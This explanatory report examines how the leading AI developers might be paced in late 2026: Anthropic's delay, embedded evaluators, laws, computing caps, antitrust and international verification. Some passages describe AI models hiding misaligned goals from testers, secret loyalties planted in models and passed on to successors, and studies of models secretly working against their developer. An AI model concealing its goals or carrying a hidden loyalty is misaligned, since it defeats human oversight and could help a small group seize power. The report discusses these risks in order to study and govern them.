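These are medians, and Lifland thinks the pretraining figure is slightly too low. Six weeks becomes a few days because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. The delay also happens only once, while the waiting period would apply to every new frontier model.

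During the 14-day wait, the company can still use its older models, so it loses only the extra progress the new model would have allowed. The wait sets research back just over a day if the new model would make it 10% faster, and a week if the new model would double its speed. The rule would therefore slow Anthropic most when models improve fastest, which is when a pause would be most useful and the company would be most tempted to drop the rule.

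Lifland calls the effect of the waiting period "non-negligible" and values it partly as practice. Amodei wants a law that would make all frontier developers wait 60 to 90 days. But Lifland thinks making the risk very small requires many years of slowdown, which no company could manage alone.

### Nobody can check the calendar

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when pretraining starts. Anthropic had also already told investors, in its stock market filing of 26 October, that it had put off pretraining for "more than a month". In the same filing, it warned that safety measures could slow it relative to competitors.

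The filing is some evidence that the delay is real, because a false statement to investors can have legal consequences. It also suggests that Anthropic did not make the decision for the November headlines. But it doesn't prove that the company would otherwise have started in November, or that its research slowed down. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the day of the announcement. Investors clearly did not panic, but the rise is little evidence that they liked the delay, because index funds had to buy the shares that day anyway.

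The waiting period is harder to verify than the delay. Anthropic decides what counts as safety research, and many projects advance both safety and capabilities. Better tools for studying a model's reasoning, for example, could also help improve the model. An evaluator could judge such cases, but according to Tech Trenches, Amodei does not say that anyone will check the 14 days or publish a record of which projects used the new model. Anthropic could easily solve much of this problem by letting METR inspect those records and report any exceptions.

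### Evaluators inside Anthropic

METR has six people working inside Anthropic. Anthropic staff may talk to them much as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risks. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or company practices. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), a Spanish-language news report, Anthropic can demand redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR may say publicly that it thinks a redaction was unjustified. METR also keeps the team's work from METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

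Other evaluators have less freedom. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of evaluators, with METR alone at the top. SecureBio, a charity that works on biological risks, is in the lowest tier and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. According to the report, Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, and Anthropic became more open during the negotiations.

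METR's terms are a clear improvement on earlier practice. It takes donations and accepts no payment from developers, though they give it free use of their models. In six months it raised commitments of about $71 million, so it doesn't need a developer's money to survive. But it still needs a developer's permission for access, and when METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its post.

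The November report on Anthropic's acceleration gives some idea of what this kind of access can achieve, though that project began before the embedded arrangement and is separate from it. Anthropic allowed METR to publish a conclusion that was awkward for a company about to list its shares. But Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful, so the public has to trust METR's judgement more than it should. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

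His second reason is serious for anyone who wants to slow the race. It also gives a leading developer grounds to hide the most alarming evidence about its own acceleration. A second evaluator with the same access could check METR's reasoning without publishing the details, but so far only METR has that level of access.

### Evaluators inside OpenAI

Altman promised "employee-like access" in September. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other research groups, called Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms for Apollo are the most detailed:

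| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Talking to staff | Freely, outside a few categories | Approved staff; OpenAI must know before substantive talks with others |
| Out of reach | Customer data, legal advice, model architecture | Internal Slack messages, and whatever OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
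| Publishing | No veto, narrow redactions | OpenAI may redact confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

Apollo will examine whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company and whether the company's safeguards would detect this. If an employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

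The other projects are narrower. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which OpenAI acknowledges is less than METR proposed. Transluce has six weeks to study the company's alignment tests and can't publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers, which makes it more of a contractor than an auditor. Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, but he thinks all four are good choices and worth having.

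Tomek Korbak, one of the safety researchers OpenAI fired in October, called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise" that the company wants to abandon. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators, and that they can ask to speak to more staff. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI also often approves who is on the evaluators' teams. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the published terms support much of the magazine's criticism.

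OpenAI's limits on conversations may matter more than its limits on data. The outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which often missed important details. An employee who knows where a problem is can save an evaluator weeks of searching. Employees may hesitate to speak to an outsider if OpenAI has to hear about it first, especially after the October dismissals.

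An evaluator who finds a broken promise can publish the finding but can't stop a training run. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, a French news report, Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. Bank examiners work for an authority that can fine a bank or restrict its business, and the bank can't make them leave.

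## How could governments limit a leading developer?

A government can fine a developer, order it to withdraw a model or forbid it to train the next one, whereas outside evaluators can only report what they find. A government can also bind all the companies in its jurisdiction at once, so that none has to slow down first. Without such a rule, each company's caution depends partly on its rivals. Rodriguez (2026) points out in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that OpenAI changed its safety framework in 2025 to let it relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them.

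### What the law already requires

Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). The rules that bind American developers in December 2026 therefore come mainly from the European Union and a few states.

The EU's AI Act is the strictest of these laws. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model for serious dangers, reduce them, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to examine models itself and fine developers. It can also ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine developers that refuse.

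The Act mainly covers models that a developer puts on the European market, and it exempts research and testing before that. A company could therefore keep a new model inside its laboratory and use it to develop a successor without having to meet most of the Act's requirements.

American state laws cover a little more of what developers do internally. California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks they find in their internal use of frontier models, and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires such reports within 72 hours. Illinois passed its own transparency law, SB 315, in 2026. Amodei says in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Anthropic supported all three.

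| Measure | Conduct it reaches | Who enforces it | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Release in the EU, plus notice of very large training runs | European Commission | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Release, plus reports on internal use | State attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as California's law | State attorney general | $1 million, or $3 million for later violations |
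| White House Accord | Companies' own controls and audits | Nobody | None |

With annualised revenue of $81 billion, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every six and a half minutes, so the state fines can hardly deter it by themselves. The largest European fine would be about $2.4 billion. But neither the EU nor the states require developers to get permission before training a model.

Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). No law enforces these promises. A company that lied about keeping them might be held liable for deceiving customers or investors, but it could openly drop them with few consequences.

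### The administration's case against slowing down

Trump rejects a slowdown because he fears losing ground to China, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*. In March 2026 the White House also asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" for AI.

The technology industry supports uniform rules too. Matt Schruers, who heads the trade group CCIA, says conflicting state laws are hardest on small businesses. His group estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Nearly all of that would be extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out.

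The administration is right that no American law can bind a laboratory in Beijing, and that a long halt in the United States alone would eventually put China ahead. These points are weaker arguments against a moderate slowdown. *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that America's real advantage is its computing power for AI, which is about nine times China's. China would need years to match that, whereas its research is only a few months behind. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped completely, since Chinese developers would have no newer American models to copy.

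Both estimates come from people who favour pacing, and both become less reassuring if China obtains more advanced chips. The administration has been inconsistent about chip sales to China. In December 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026 it had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips, but none had shipped, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

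The administration opposes general limits on the industry, but in June it used an order against Anthropic to restrict two particular models.

### The fight over state laws

The White House has also tried to stop states from acting where Congress has not. An executive order of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and withheld some broadband funds from states whose AI laws it considered "onerous". In February 2026 the White House wrote to a Utah Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a state bill on AI safety plans and incident reports. The bill had cleared a state House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) recounts. Its Republican sponsor plans to reintroduce it.

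In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal regulation overrides some state AI laws where the two conflict. The privacy group EPIC replies that neither a president nor an agency can cancel a state law without an act of Congress. No court had settled the question by late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

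Congress could regulate leading developers through the FRONTIER Act, a House bill covering those that train models with more than 10^26 operations. The first version would have stopped states from adding their own requirements for risk transparency, audits and incident reports. In November its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, announced a rewrite that would preserve stricter state laws. Lau and colleagues report that the new version would also require disclosures and audits for recursive self-improvement. The bill's Republican sponsor has not agreed to the rewrite.

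In January 2027 Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes it needs to pass. But overriding a presidential veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, so at least 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives would have to join the Democrats. Wiblin thinks narrower measures, such as a duty to protect model weights from theft, could win that much support. A binding limit on the pace of AI development probably needs either Trump's consent or much more alarm among Republicans.

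The AI Futures Project believes the US government could already require companies to pace AI development without waiting for Congress, although some of its proposals may need new legislation. A reader of the AI Futures Project doubted this, because no existing statute mentions limits on training runs or on how companies divide their computing power. The reader added that the Supreme Court recently refused to apply an emergency powers law, one of the statutes the government would be most likely to use, to peacetime tariffs.

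### Amodei's five principles

Amodei's proposals of 30 November 2026 would fill most of the gaps in current laws. They would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, which would have to assess a model's risks when they start training it and when they first use it internally, as well as before release, and publicly report serious incidents. A government agency or a government-licensed private body would test each model for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Each of these companies would also have to admit embedded evaluators.

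The other two principles concern speed. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days after training a much more capable model before using it to improve later ones, and an agency could extend this period. The authorities could also block the training or use of a model that passed a certain level of capability without matching improvements in safety. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Amodei doesn't propose values for these levels. He would leave them to a qualified agency, such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

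In June Amodei compared frontier models to aircraft and called for governments to have the power to block their release. In November he proposed extending that power to training and internal use. A rule covering only releases would not have applied to the research model that led the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI never released it.

He also wants federal law to set minimum standards that states can exceed in most areas. A company that obeyed the rules would still be liable for harm it caused through carelessness (Mynavi News, *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱*, 2026). Mowshowitz agrees on both points but thinks liability is not enough on its own because the incentives are misaligned.

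Some critics doubt that Anthropic means it. Charlie Bullock of the legal think tank LawAI likes much of the essay, but says Anthropic has supported only one federal bill. That bill, an industry draft from October, would have overridden certain state laws and let the government block a model only when it threatened imminent catastrophe (Common Dreams (2026)). Anthropic's support for the three state laws counts against Bullock's broader claim that the company wants as little oversight as possible. As a fair test, Bullock suggests that someone write a bill based on the five principles and that Anthropic say publicly whether it supports the bill.

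### A ban, a standards body and common limits

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026, would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual capabilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules are in place.

The pause is easier to enforce than the ban. The AI Futures Project suggests making companies use all their computing power to serve customers, which would leave none for training. Companies could still collect data for later and let human researchers look for more efficient methods. To enforce the ban, officials would have to decide before a training run whether it might produce superintelligence. They would need thresholds for capability or computing power, much like those in the milder proposals.

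Lifland wants a pause as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the United States is serious about an agreement. If China seemed determined to race anyway, he would resume development as slowly as the American lead allowed. In *Press Play To Continue*, Leicht argues that even people who care only about catastrophic risk should oppose a pause. He expects support to fade and thinks the versions most likely to become law would set safety back.

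Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body, which could update technical rules faster than Congress can. Its power over a leading developer would depend on whether the developer could leave. FINRA, a private body that oversees American stockbrokers, can fine and expel its members because federal law requires most brokers to belong. If membership were voluntary, companies could quit the body when its rules became expensive, just as they can abandon their own promises.

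In a post on 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers commit to common limits on capability until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. The limits would rely partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and partly on "other measurements". The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports that Altman endorsed the idea, but that Pachocki gave no starting limit or date. Perplexity is easy to measure, but reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking without improving its prediction of text, so the limits would have to depend heavily on the other measurements.

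### Waiting periods, safety thresholds and computing caps

Amodei would combine a waiting period with capability thresholds, and prefers both to a cap on computing power. Several researchers at the AI Futures Project would rather start with the cap.

**Waiting periods.** Lifland estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay an AI that fully automates AI research by about two months. It would delay an AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months, since the wait recurs with each new model. Both figures are medians from wide ranges, and Lifland stresses that they are highly uncertain. He assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, which he calls generous. Amodei's version covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company might avoid the wait by improving its models in small steps.

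Dario Amodei's waiting periods would delay self-improving AI by much less than their total length, because research would continue with older models, as it does during Anthropic's 14-day wait. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes for the sake of argument that self-improving AI needs six more generations to reach the level he worries about. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months, but the actual delay would be much shorter. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI calls the waiting periods "too fast" and says they would let the industry get dangerously close to full recursive self-improvement.

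People who doubt that AI will speed up research much can accept a waiting period, because they should expect it to slow research only a little. The rule would also encourage companies to release a model publicly before their own researchers use it to build the next one. The AI Futures Project suggests a wait of nine months.

**Safety thresholds.** In July 2026 the AI Futures Project thought the best system would limit risk directly, if a government could run it well. Several outside assessors would estimate the probability that each company would cause a catastrophe, and the government would set the maximum allowed probability. Companies would have a reason to choose safer designs, including ones that keep a model's reasoning readable, and could go faster whenever it was safe.

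In the AI Futures Project's example, a race at full speed carries a 75% risk that AI takes over, and the rule cuts this to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. The rule limits each company to a risk of about 1% a month, so three companies at the limit would reach a combined risk of about 40% in 17 months. By comparison, American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

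Nobody knows how to make such estimates reliably. By November two of the project's researchers, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, were arguing that regulating models case by case would fail for this reason.

A computing cap limits the share of its computing power that a company may use to make models more capable. The company could use the rest to serve customers or study safety. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would add a year before an *intelligence explosion*, a very rapid rise in capability as AI improves AI. They do not think a year is enough to make AI safe, and want governments to use that year to prepare a more lasting arrangement.

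In Larsen and Dean's example, a company initially uses 64% of its computing power for capability research, so a 15% cap would halve that share a little over twice. By the earlier rule of thumb that each doubling is worth three months, the cap would shorten a seven-month lead over China by about six months. This estimate assumes Chinese developers continue at their present speed, although they would have less to copy.

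The effect of a cap on computing power also depends on how much progress needs that power. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models the length of tasks that AI can complete, and finds that this length grows half as fast if computing power grows half as fast. But the model assumes that better methods come from experiments that use a lot of computing power. If AI could find better methods with very few experiments, a cap would slow progress much less.

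| | Waiting period | Safety thresholds | Computing cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it limits | Use of the newest models in research | Training or use of models that outrun their safeguards | Computing power for capability research |
| Estimated delay | 2 months to automated research, 3.5 to 5 to automated white-collar work | Depends on the thresholds | About a year, with a 15% cap |
| When it slows progress most | When new models speed up research a lot | When danger grows faster than safety | Early, at lower levels of capability |
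| What inspectors must judge | Which projects used which model | How dangerous a model is | What each computer was doing |

All three limits need inspectors, but the cap requires the most factual judgement from them, and it also helps enforce the other two. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, points out that a company could break a waiting period on unmonitored computers. He wants companies to report how they use all their computing power and auditors to check the reports, even before any limit applies.

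A company under pressure could still cheat by recording capability research as safety research, or by paying another firm to generate training data. Dean and Larsen (2026), in the full version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, concede that basic audits would not be reliable enough, but think stronger ones could limit the error to about 6%. To deter disguised research, the AI Futures Project proposes making companies publish what they do with the computing power they reserve for safety, so that any capability research done with it would also help their competitors.

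### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

If governments do not impose limits, companies could agree on some themselves, as Pachocki proposes. But the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids agreements between rivals that unreasonably restrain trade. When competitors simply agree to produce less, courts usually find the agreement illegal without asking whether it did any good. If Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to delay their next models, their customers would wait longer for better products, and neither company would risk losing business to the other. Such an agreement can bring a company a fine of up to $100 million and its executives up to ten years in prison. Customers can sue for three times their losses.

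AI developers who agree to limit competition for the sake of safety may still violate antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a society had stopped its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court ruled that the society could not justify its rule by claiming that competition was itself dangerous. Developers who defended an agreement by claiming that racing makes AI unsafe would be making a similar argument.

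Companies face less antitrust risk when they agree on how to test models, because courts weigh the benefits of technical standards against the harm to competition. An agreement about when to train or release a model is riskier. Supporters of coordination therefore want an exemption that would let companies agree on safety and pace. Congress has created narrower protections before, such as the Defense Production Act's defence against antitrust claims for companies that join certain government-approved agreements. An exemption for AI would need close supervision, since executives who can lawfully discuss release dates could easily discuss prices too.

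Altman says companies need not wait for an exemption, and they have lawful options without one. A company may slow down on its own and announce it, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2026. Companies may also jointly ask for a law that binds them all, because courts protect joint petitions to the government. A company may also copy a rival's restraint, provided the two have not agreed to it. Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests that such copying can sometimes sustain a slower pace if each company can see what the other is doing. Published audits of computing power would help them see this without requiring any promise between rivals.

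### Using competition law against the leader

Competition law could also restrain a developer that got far ahead. American law lets a company win a monopoly by making a better product, but not by shutting out its rivals. In the EU, a dominant company that abuses its position can face a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. A leading developer might break these laws by, for example, buying up the supply of chips to keep them from competitors. Regulators can also block it from buying a promising rival.

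Anthropic receives 55% of business spending on access to language models, which is probably too small a share for an American court to call it a monopolist. Monopoly cases are also slow. The Justice Department sued Google over its search engine in October 2020, won in August 2024 and obtained remedies in September 2025. No AI developer has held a lead for nearly that long, so a court might rule only after the lead had disappeared or become permanent. Regulators can act sooner on mergers, because they can stop a deal before it closes.

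The usual remedies under competition law could make other dangers worse. If a court broke up the leader or made it share its models, more companies could compete at the frontier. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, dividing the same resources among more firms makes the industry spend more on speed and less on safety. Sharing a model would also spread its dangerous abilities. Competition law is therefore better suited to preventing one company from gaining too much power than to keeping models under control.

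### Capture and arbitrary decisions

A regulator can end up serving the companies it oversees. Rules that only large companies can afford may protect them from newcomers, although most of the proposals reduce this problem by exempting small developers. A greater worry is that officials may depend on the leading companies to understand the models. Westover and Sheffield, quoted in Common Dreams, warn that Amodei's plan could lead to "safety-washing or regulatory capture", in which companies "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". Official approval could also make the public less watchful than it would be without a regulator.

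Using several assessors for each company would make capture harder, particularly if the companies neither chose nor paid them. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues are not certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh the costs. They would reject any new regulator that someone could easily misuse, for example to concentrate power in a few companies, and they want to avoid rules that put cautious developers at a disadvantage.

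A government can also use safety rules to punish a company it dislikes. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic makes this a realistic worry. If officials had had the power to block models, they could have called Claude too dangerous instead of calling Anthropic a supply chain risk, and judges might have found that harder to question. In June Amodei wanted to limit this power to cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research that could worsen those risks, with protections against political favouritism.

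Lifland thinks disputed judgements are unavoidable while the science of assessing risk is so weak, but would still rather the government made them than the companies did. If the government does make them, it should have to apply the same tests to every company and give its reasons in writing, and courts should decide appeals within weeks, not the six months that Anthropic's California case took.

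Computing caps are harder to abuse than limits that depend on an assessor's judgment. The AI Futures Project points out that a percentage limit applies equally to every frontier company, so a government can't easily use it against just one. A company could still bribe officials to ignore a violation, but investigators could more easily prove that it exceeded its limit than that an assessor was biased.

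### How a small group could use AI to seize power

The most serious abuse of frontier AI would be using it to take over the state. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, do this in an established democracy, because it could replace the soldiers and officials who might otherwise refuse to help.

Davidson and colleagues describe three ways a person or small group could use AI to seize power. A head of government could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey only him. Someone at a developer could give models a secret loyalty, which would stay hidden while the government and armed forces came to rely on them. If those models helped build their successors, they could pass the loyalty on. Finally, a few people could have sole access to models far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking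 or designing weapons.

Even a developer that was careful in other ways could end up with sole access. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* describes a laboratory that builds AI safely but keeps tight control of an AI workforce that can outthink millions of leading experts. Such a laboratory could gain enormous power illegitimately without releasing a dangerous product.

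Davidson and colleagues want developers to adopt rules that forbid their models to assist a coup, including models sold to governments. They also want independent teams to search models and training data for secret loyalties, and security strong enough to stop even a company's top executives from tampering with models. They say developers should disclose their models' capabilities and their use of computing power, and give several independent groups access to their best models.

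Under the proposals, governments would also make these safeguards compulsory and give legislators enough technical expertise to supervise frontier projects. Davidson and colleagues want armed forces to buy AI from several suppliers and want military AI to follow the law. They advise governments not to merge frontier development into a single national project unless that is necessary to reduce other risks. Amodei similarly wants autonomous weapons to respond to court orders and legislation as well as to senior commanders.

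The proposal to share access conflicts with other safety measures, because letting more people use a powerful model creates more chances for theft and misuse. Davidson and colleagues' approach works best if the extra users are bodies that can watch the government and each other, such as legislatures, courts and independent evaluators, since giving them access does not require releasing the model to the public.

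Limits on a leading developer can make a coup easier or harder, depending on how legislators write them. If a law keeps a model from the public for months but lets its developer and a few officials use it, they have the sole access that Davidson and colleagues fear. A waiting period that applies to the developer's own research gives them less of that advantage, and may encourage the developer to release the model sooner.

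## What limits could hold across borders?

A national law slows only the companies under it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States stopped all frontier development, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China stopped, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone. The six-month estimate is close to the present gap, so it seems to assume that Chinese developers would keep up their pace, unlike the AI Futures Project's estimate of about a year.

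### How much time safety needs

Amodei thinks an extra year or two of work on alignment would greatly reduce the danger. He wrote in November that developers could make the risks "very small" with the right choices, and that pausing was "both infeasible and undesirable". He fears that a pause would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, and he also considers the harm delay would do. His own father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. He does want the United States to coordinate with China on safety, but only while keeping its export controls.

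Lifland thinks Amodei believes a slowdown in the United States alone could be enough, though Amodei doesn't say so outright. Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project think it would take many years to make the risk very small, longer than any American lead, so they conclude that the United States probably needs an agreement with China.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the project, explained why in an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026). A model capable enough to detect that its goals differ from its developer's might hide the difference until it no longer had to, so testing could miss the worst failures. Developers may also have to stop several times and start again with a different design. As an invented example, suppose superintelligence is four model generations away, each generation needs a six-month halt for investigation, and developers must retrain two of them, which takes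 another six months each time. These delays add up to three years. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers could solve the problem even in a decade, but thinks that huge numbers of trustworthy AI researchers might do it in a few years.

Amodei and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about whether models will show their faults in time for people to correct them. Today's models often do, as OpenAI's agents did in July, but that is weak evidence about models that are better at hiding their faults. Nobody can show that a one-year slowdown is enough or that ten years are necessary. A slowdown in one country has to end when that country's lead runs out, however the research is going, whereas governments could extend an international agreement. That is a good reason to start preparing an agreement now, even for someone who shares Amodei's optimism.

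### Four designs

| | Coalition of democracies | Treaty to halt development | Plan A | Joint project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who joins | The United States and its allies, then others | The United States and China, then nearly everyone | The United States and China, then other countries with AI programmes or chip factories | Allies only, or rivals too |
| What it limits | Rivals' access to chips, and members' own pace | Large training runs and research towards superintelligence | How capable models may be, with a ceiling that rises for everyone | Frontier development outside the project |
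| How members find breaches | Export records and intelligence | Chip tracking, inspections and interviews | Monitoring of each other's data centres, and open research | Staff from several countries inside the project |
| What follows a breach | Loss of chips | Sanctions, then sabotage or force | The race resumes, without the newest data centres | Loss of votes and access |

The coalition is Amodei's entente, which would share AI's benefits with countries that joined. In his September essay, Amodei added that companies in democratic countries should agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Parts of the coalition already exist, since the United States, the Netherlands, Japan and Taiwan control most of the supply of advanced chips and the machines that make them. Its main advantage is that it does not require China's agreement. But it can slow China only by denying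 it technology, and China has objected to that for years. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which China's foreign ministry published in October 2023, opposes forming "exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI".

Scher and colleagues propose a treaty to stop progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades, while people keep using existing models. It would ban any training run that uses more than 10^24 operations. DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, used about four times that many. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval and monitoring. Outside monitored sites, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, an Nvidia chip from 2022. The United States and China would run the treaty through an executive council, which could admit other powers later.

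The allowance of 16 chips shows why Scher and colleagues also want to restrict research. An H100 can do roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training, so 16 of them would need about five years to reach 10^24 operations. But better methods have cut the operations needed for a given capability to about a third each year. After five more years at that rate, the equivalent job would take 1/243 as many operations, and the same 16 chips could finish it in about a week. A treaty that limited only chips would have to cover smaller and smaller machines, and eventually home computers. The research ban avoids this, but it is the most intrusive part of the proposal, and governments would find it hard to separate forbidden research from ordinary computer science.

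In *Plan A*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, the United States and China agree to slow down and superintelligence arrives in 2040. According to *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), written by a contributor to the scenario, both countries would raise a common ceiling on capability together. In the mid-2030s they would pause at models as good as the best human experts and use those models to work on alignment. Each country would regulate its own companies, and developers would publish their research. The project puts the chance of something like this happening at 5% to 20%. Kokotajlo thinks even Plan A would carry a 15% risk of total catastrophe, but considers every alternative worse.

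In a joint project, countries would build the most advanced AI together. CERN, the European physics laboratory, is a common model. Its member governments share the costs, have one vote each and publish the results. Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar of Forethought prefer the model of Intelsat, an international organisation founded in 1964 that built a global network of communications satellites. In *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), they argue that AGI would be mainly a commercial technology, as satellite communications were, and that the United States and its allies gained more from Intelsat than they would have if the United States had acted alone.

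### How rivals could check each other

Any agreement that includes China depends on *verification*, or checking that the other side is keeping its promises. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) explains that inspectors would start with computing power because frontier development needs enormous amounts of it, and large data centres are much easier to see than data or algorithms.

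The inspectors would first count the chips. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them, so officials could trace most existing chips through sales records and post auditors at the factories to track new ones. The AI Futures Project estimates that the two countries could find 98.5% of existing chips this way. Counting needs no new technology, so when it happens depends mostly on how soon governments grant access to the records.

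Inspectors would then have to find out what the chips are doing without learning a company's secrets. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a design in which a data centre commits to a record of its work before it knows which parts inspectors will check. The inspectors pick samples at random, and secure computers inside the building repeat the work to see whether the results match. If 1% of the jobs broke the rules, a check of 300 would have a 95% chance of catching at least one. Guards and inspectors would still have to make sure nobody had bypassed the equipment, because the record could otherwise leave out the forbidden jobs.

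Astral Codex Ten reports that this monitoring technology would take one to two years to prepare. Kokotajlo's team expects the first hardware to cost less than $10 billion and to add 0.1% to 1% to the price of each new data centre. Engineers have begun small trials. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the firm's own pilot on one rack of Nvidia chips and a test site where another company, Lucid Computing, lets a government-funded team try to defeat the equipment. But Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, points out that by the project's own assessment, core work on inspections and large-scale monitoring has not started or is behind schedule. If a serious effort began in January 2027 and took one to two years, the tools would be ready between January 2028 and January 2029. That leaves little time, because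 Kokotajlo's median date for AI to fully automate AI research is the end of 2028.

Until the devices are ready, inspectors could stay in the data centres permanently. Scher and colleagues would begin this way and later move to chips that report their own use and resist tampering. The chips would take longer because manufacturers would have to design them and then replace those already in use. Inspectors could start as soon as the two governments agreed, but they would see a lot that a rival's intelligence service would like to know. The Soviet Union had the same worry about inspectors under the Baruch Plan. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, concludes that governments could reduce the difficulties of verification to a level that nuclear inspectors have managed before, but only with substantial preparation.

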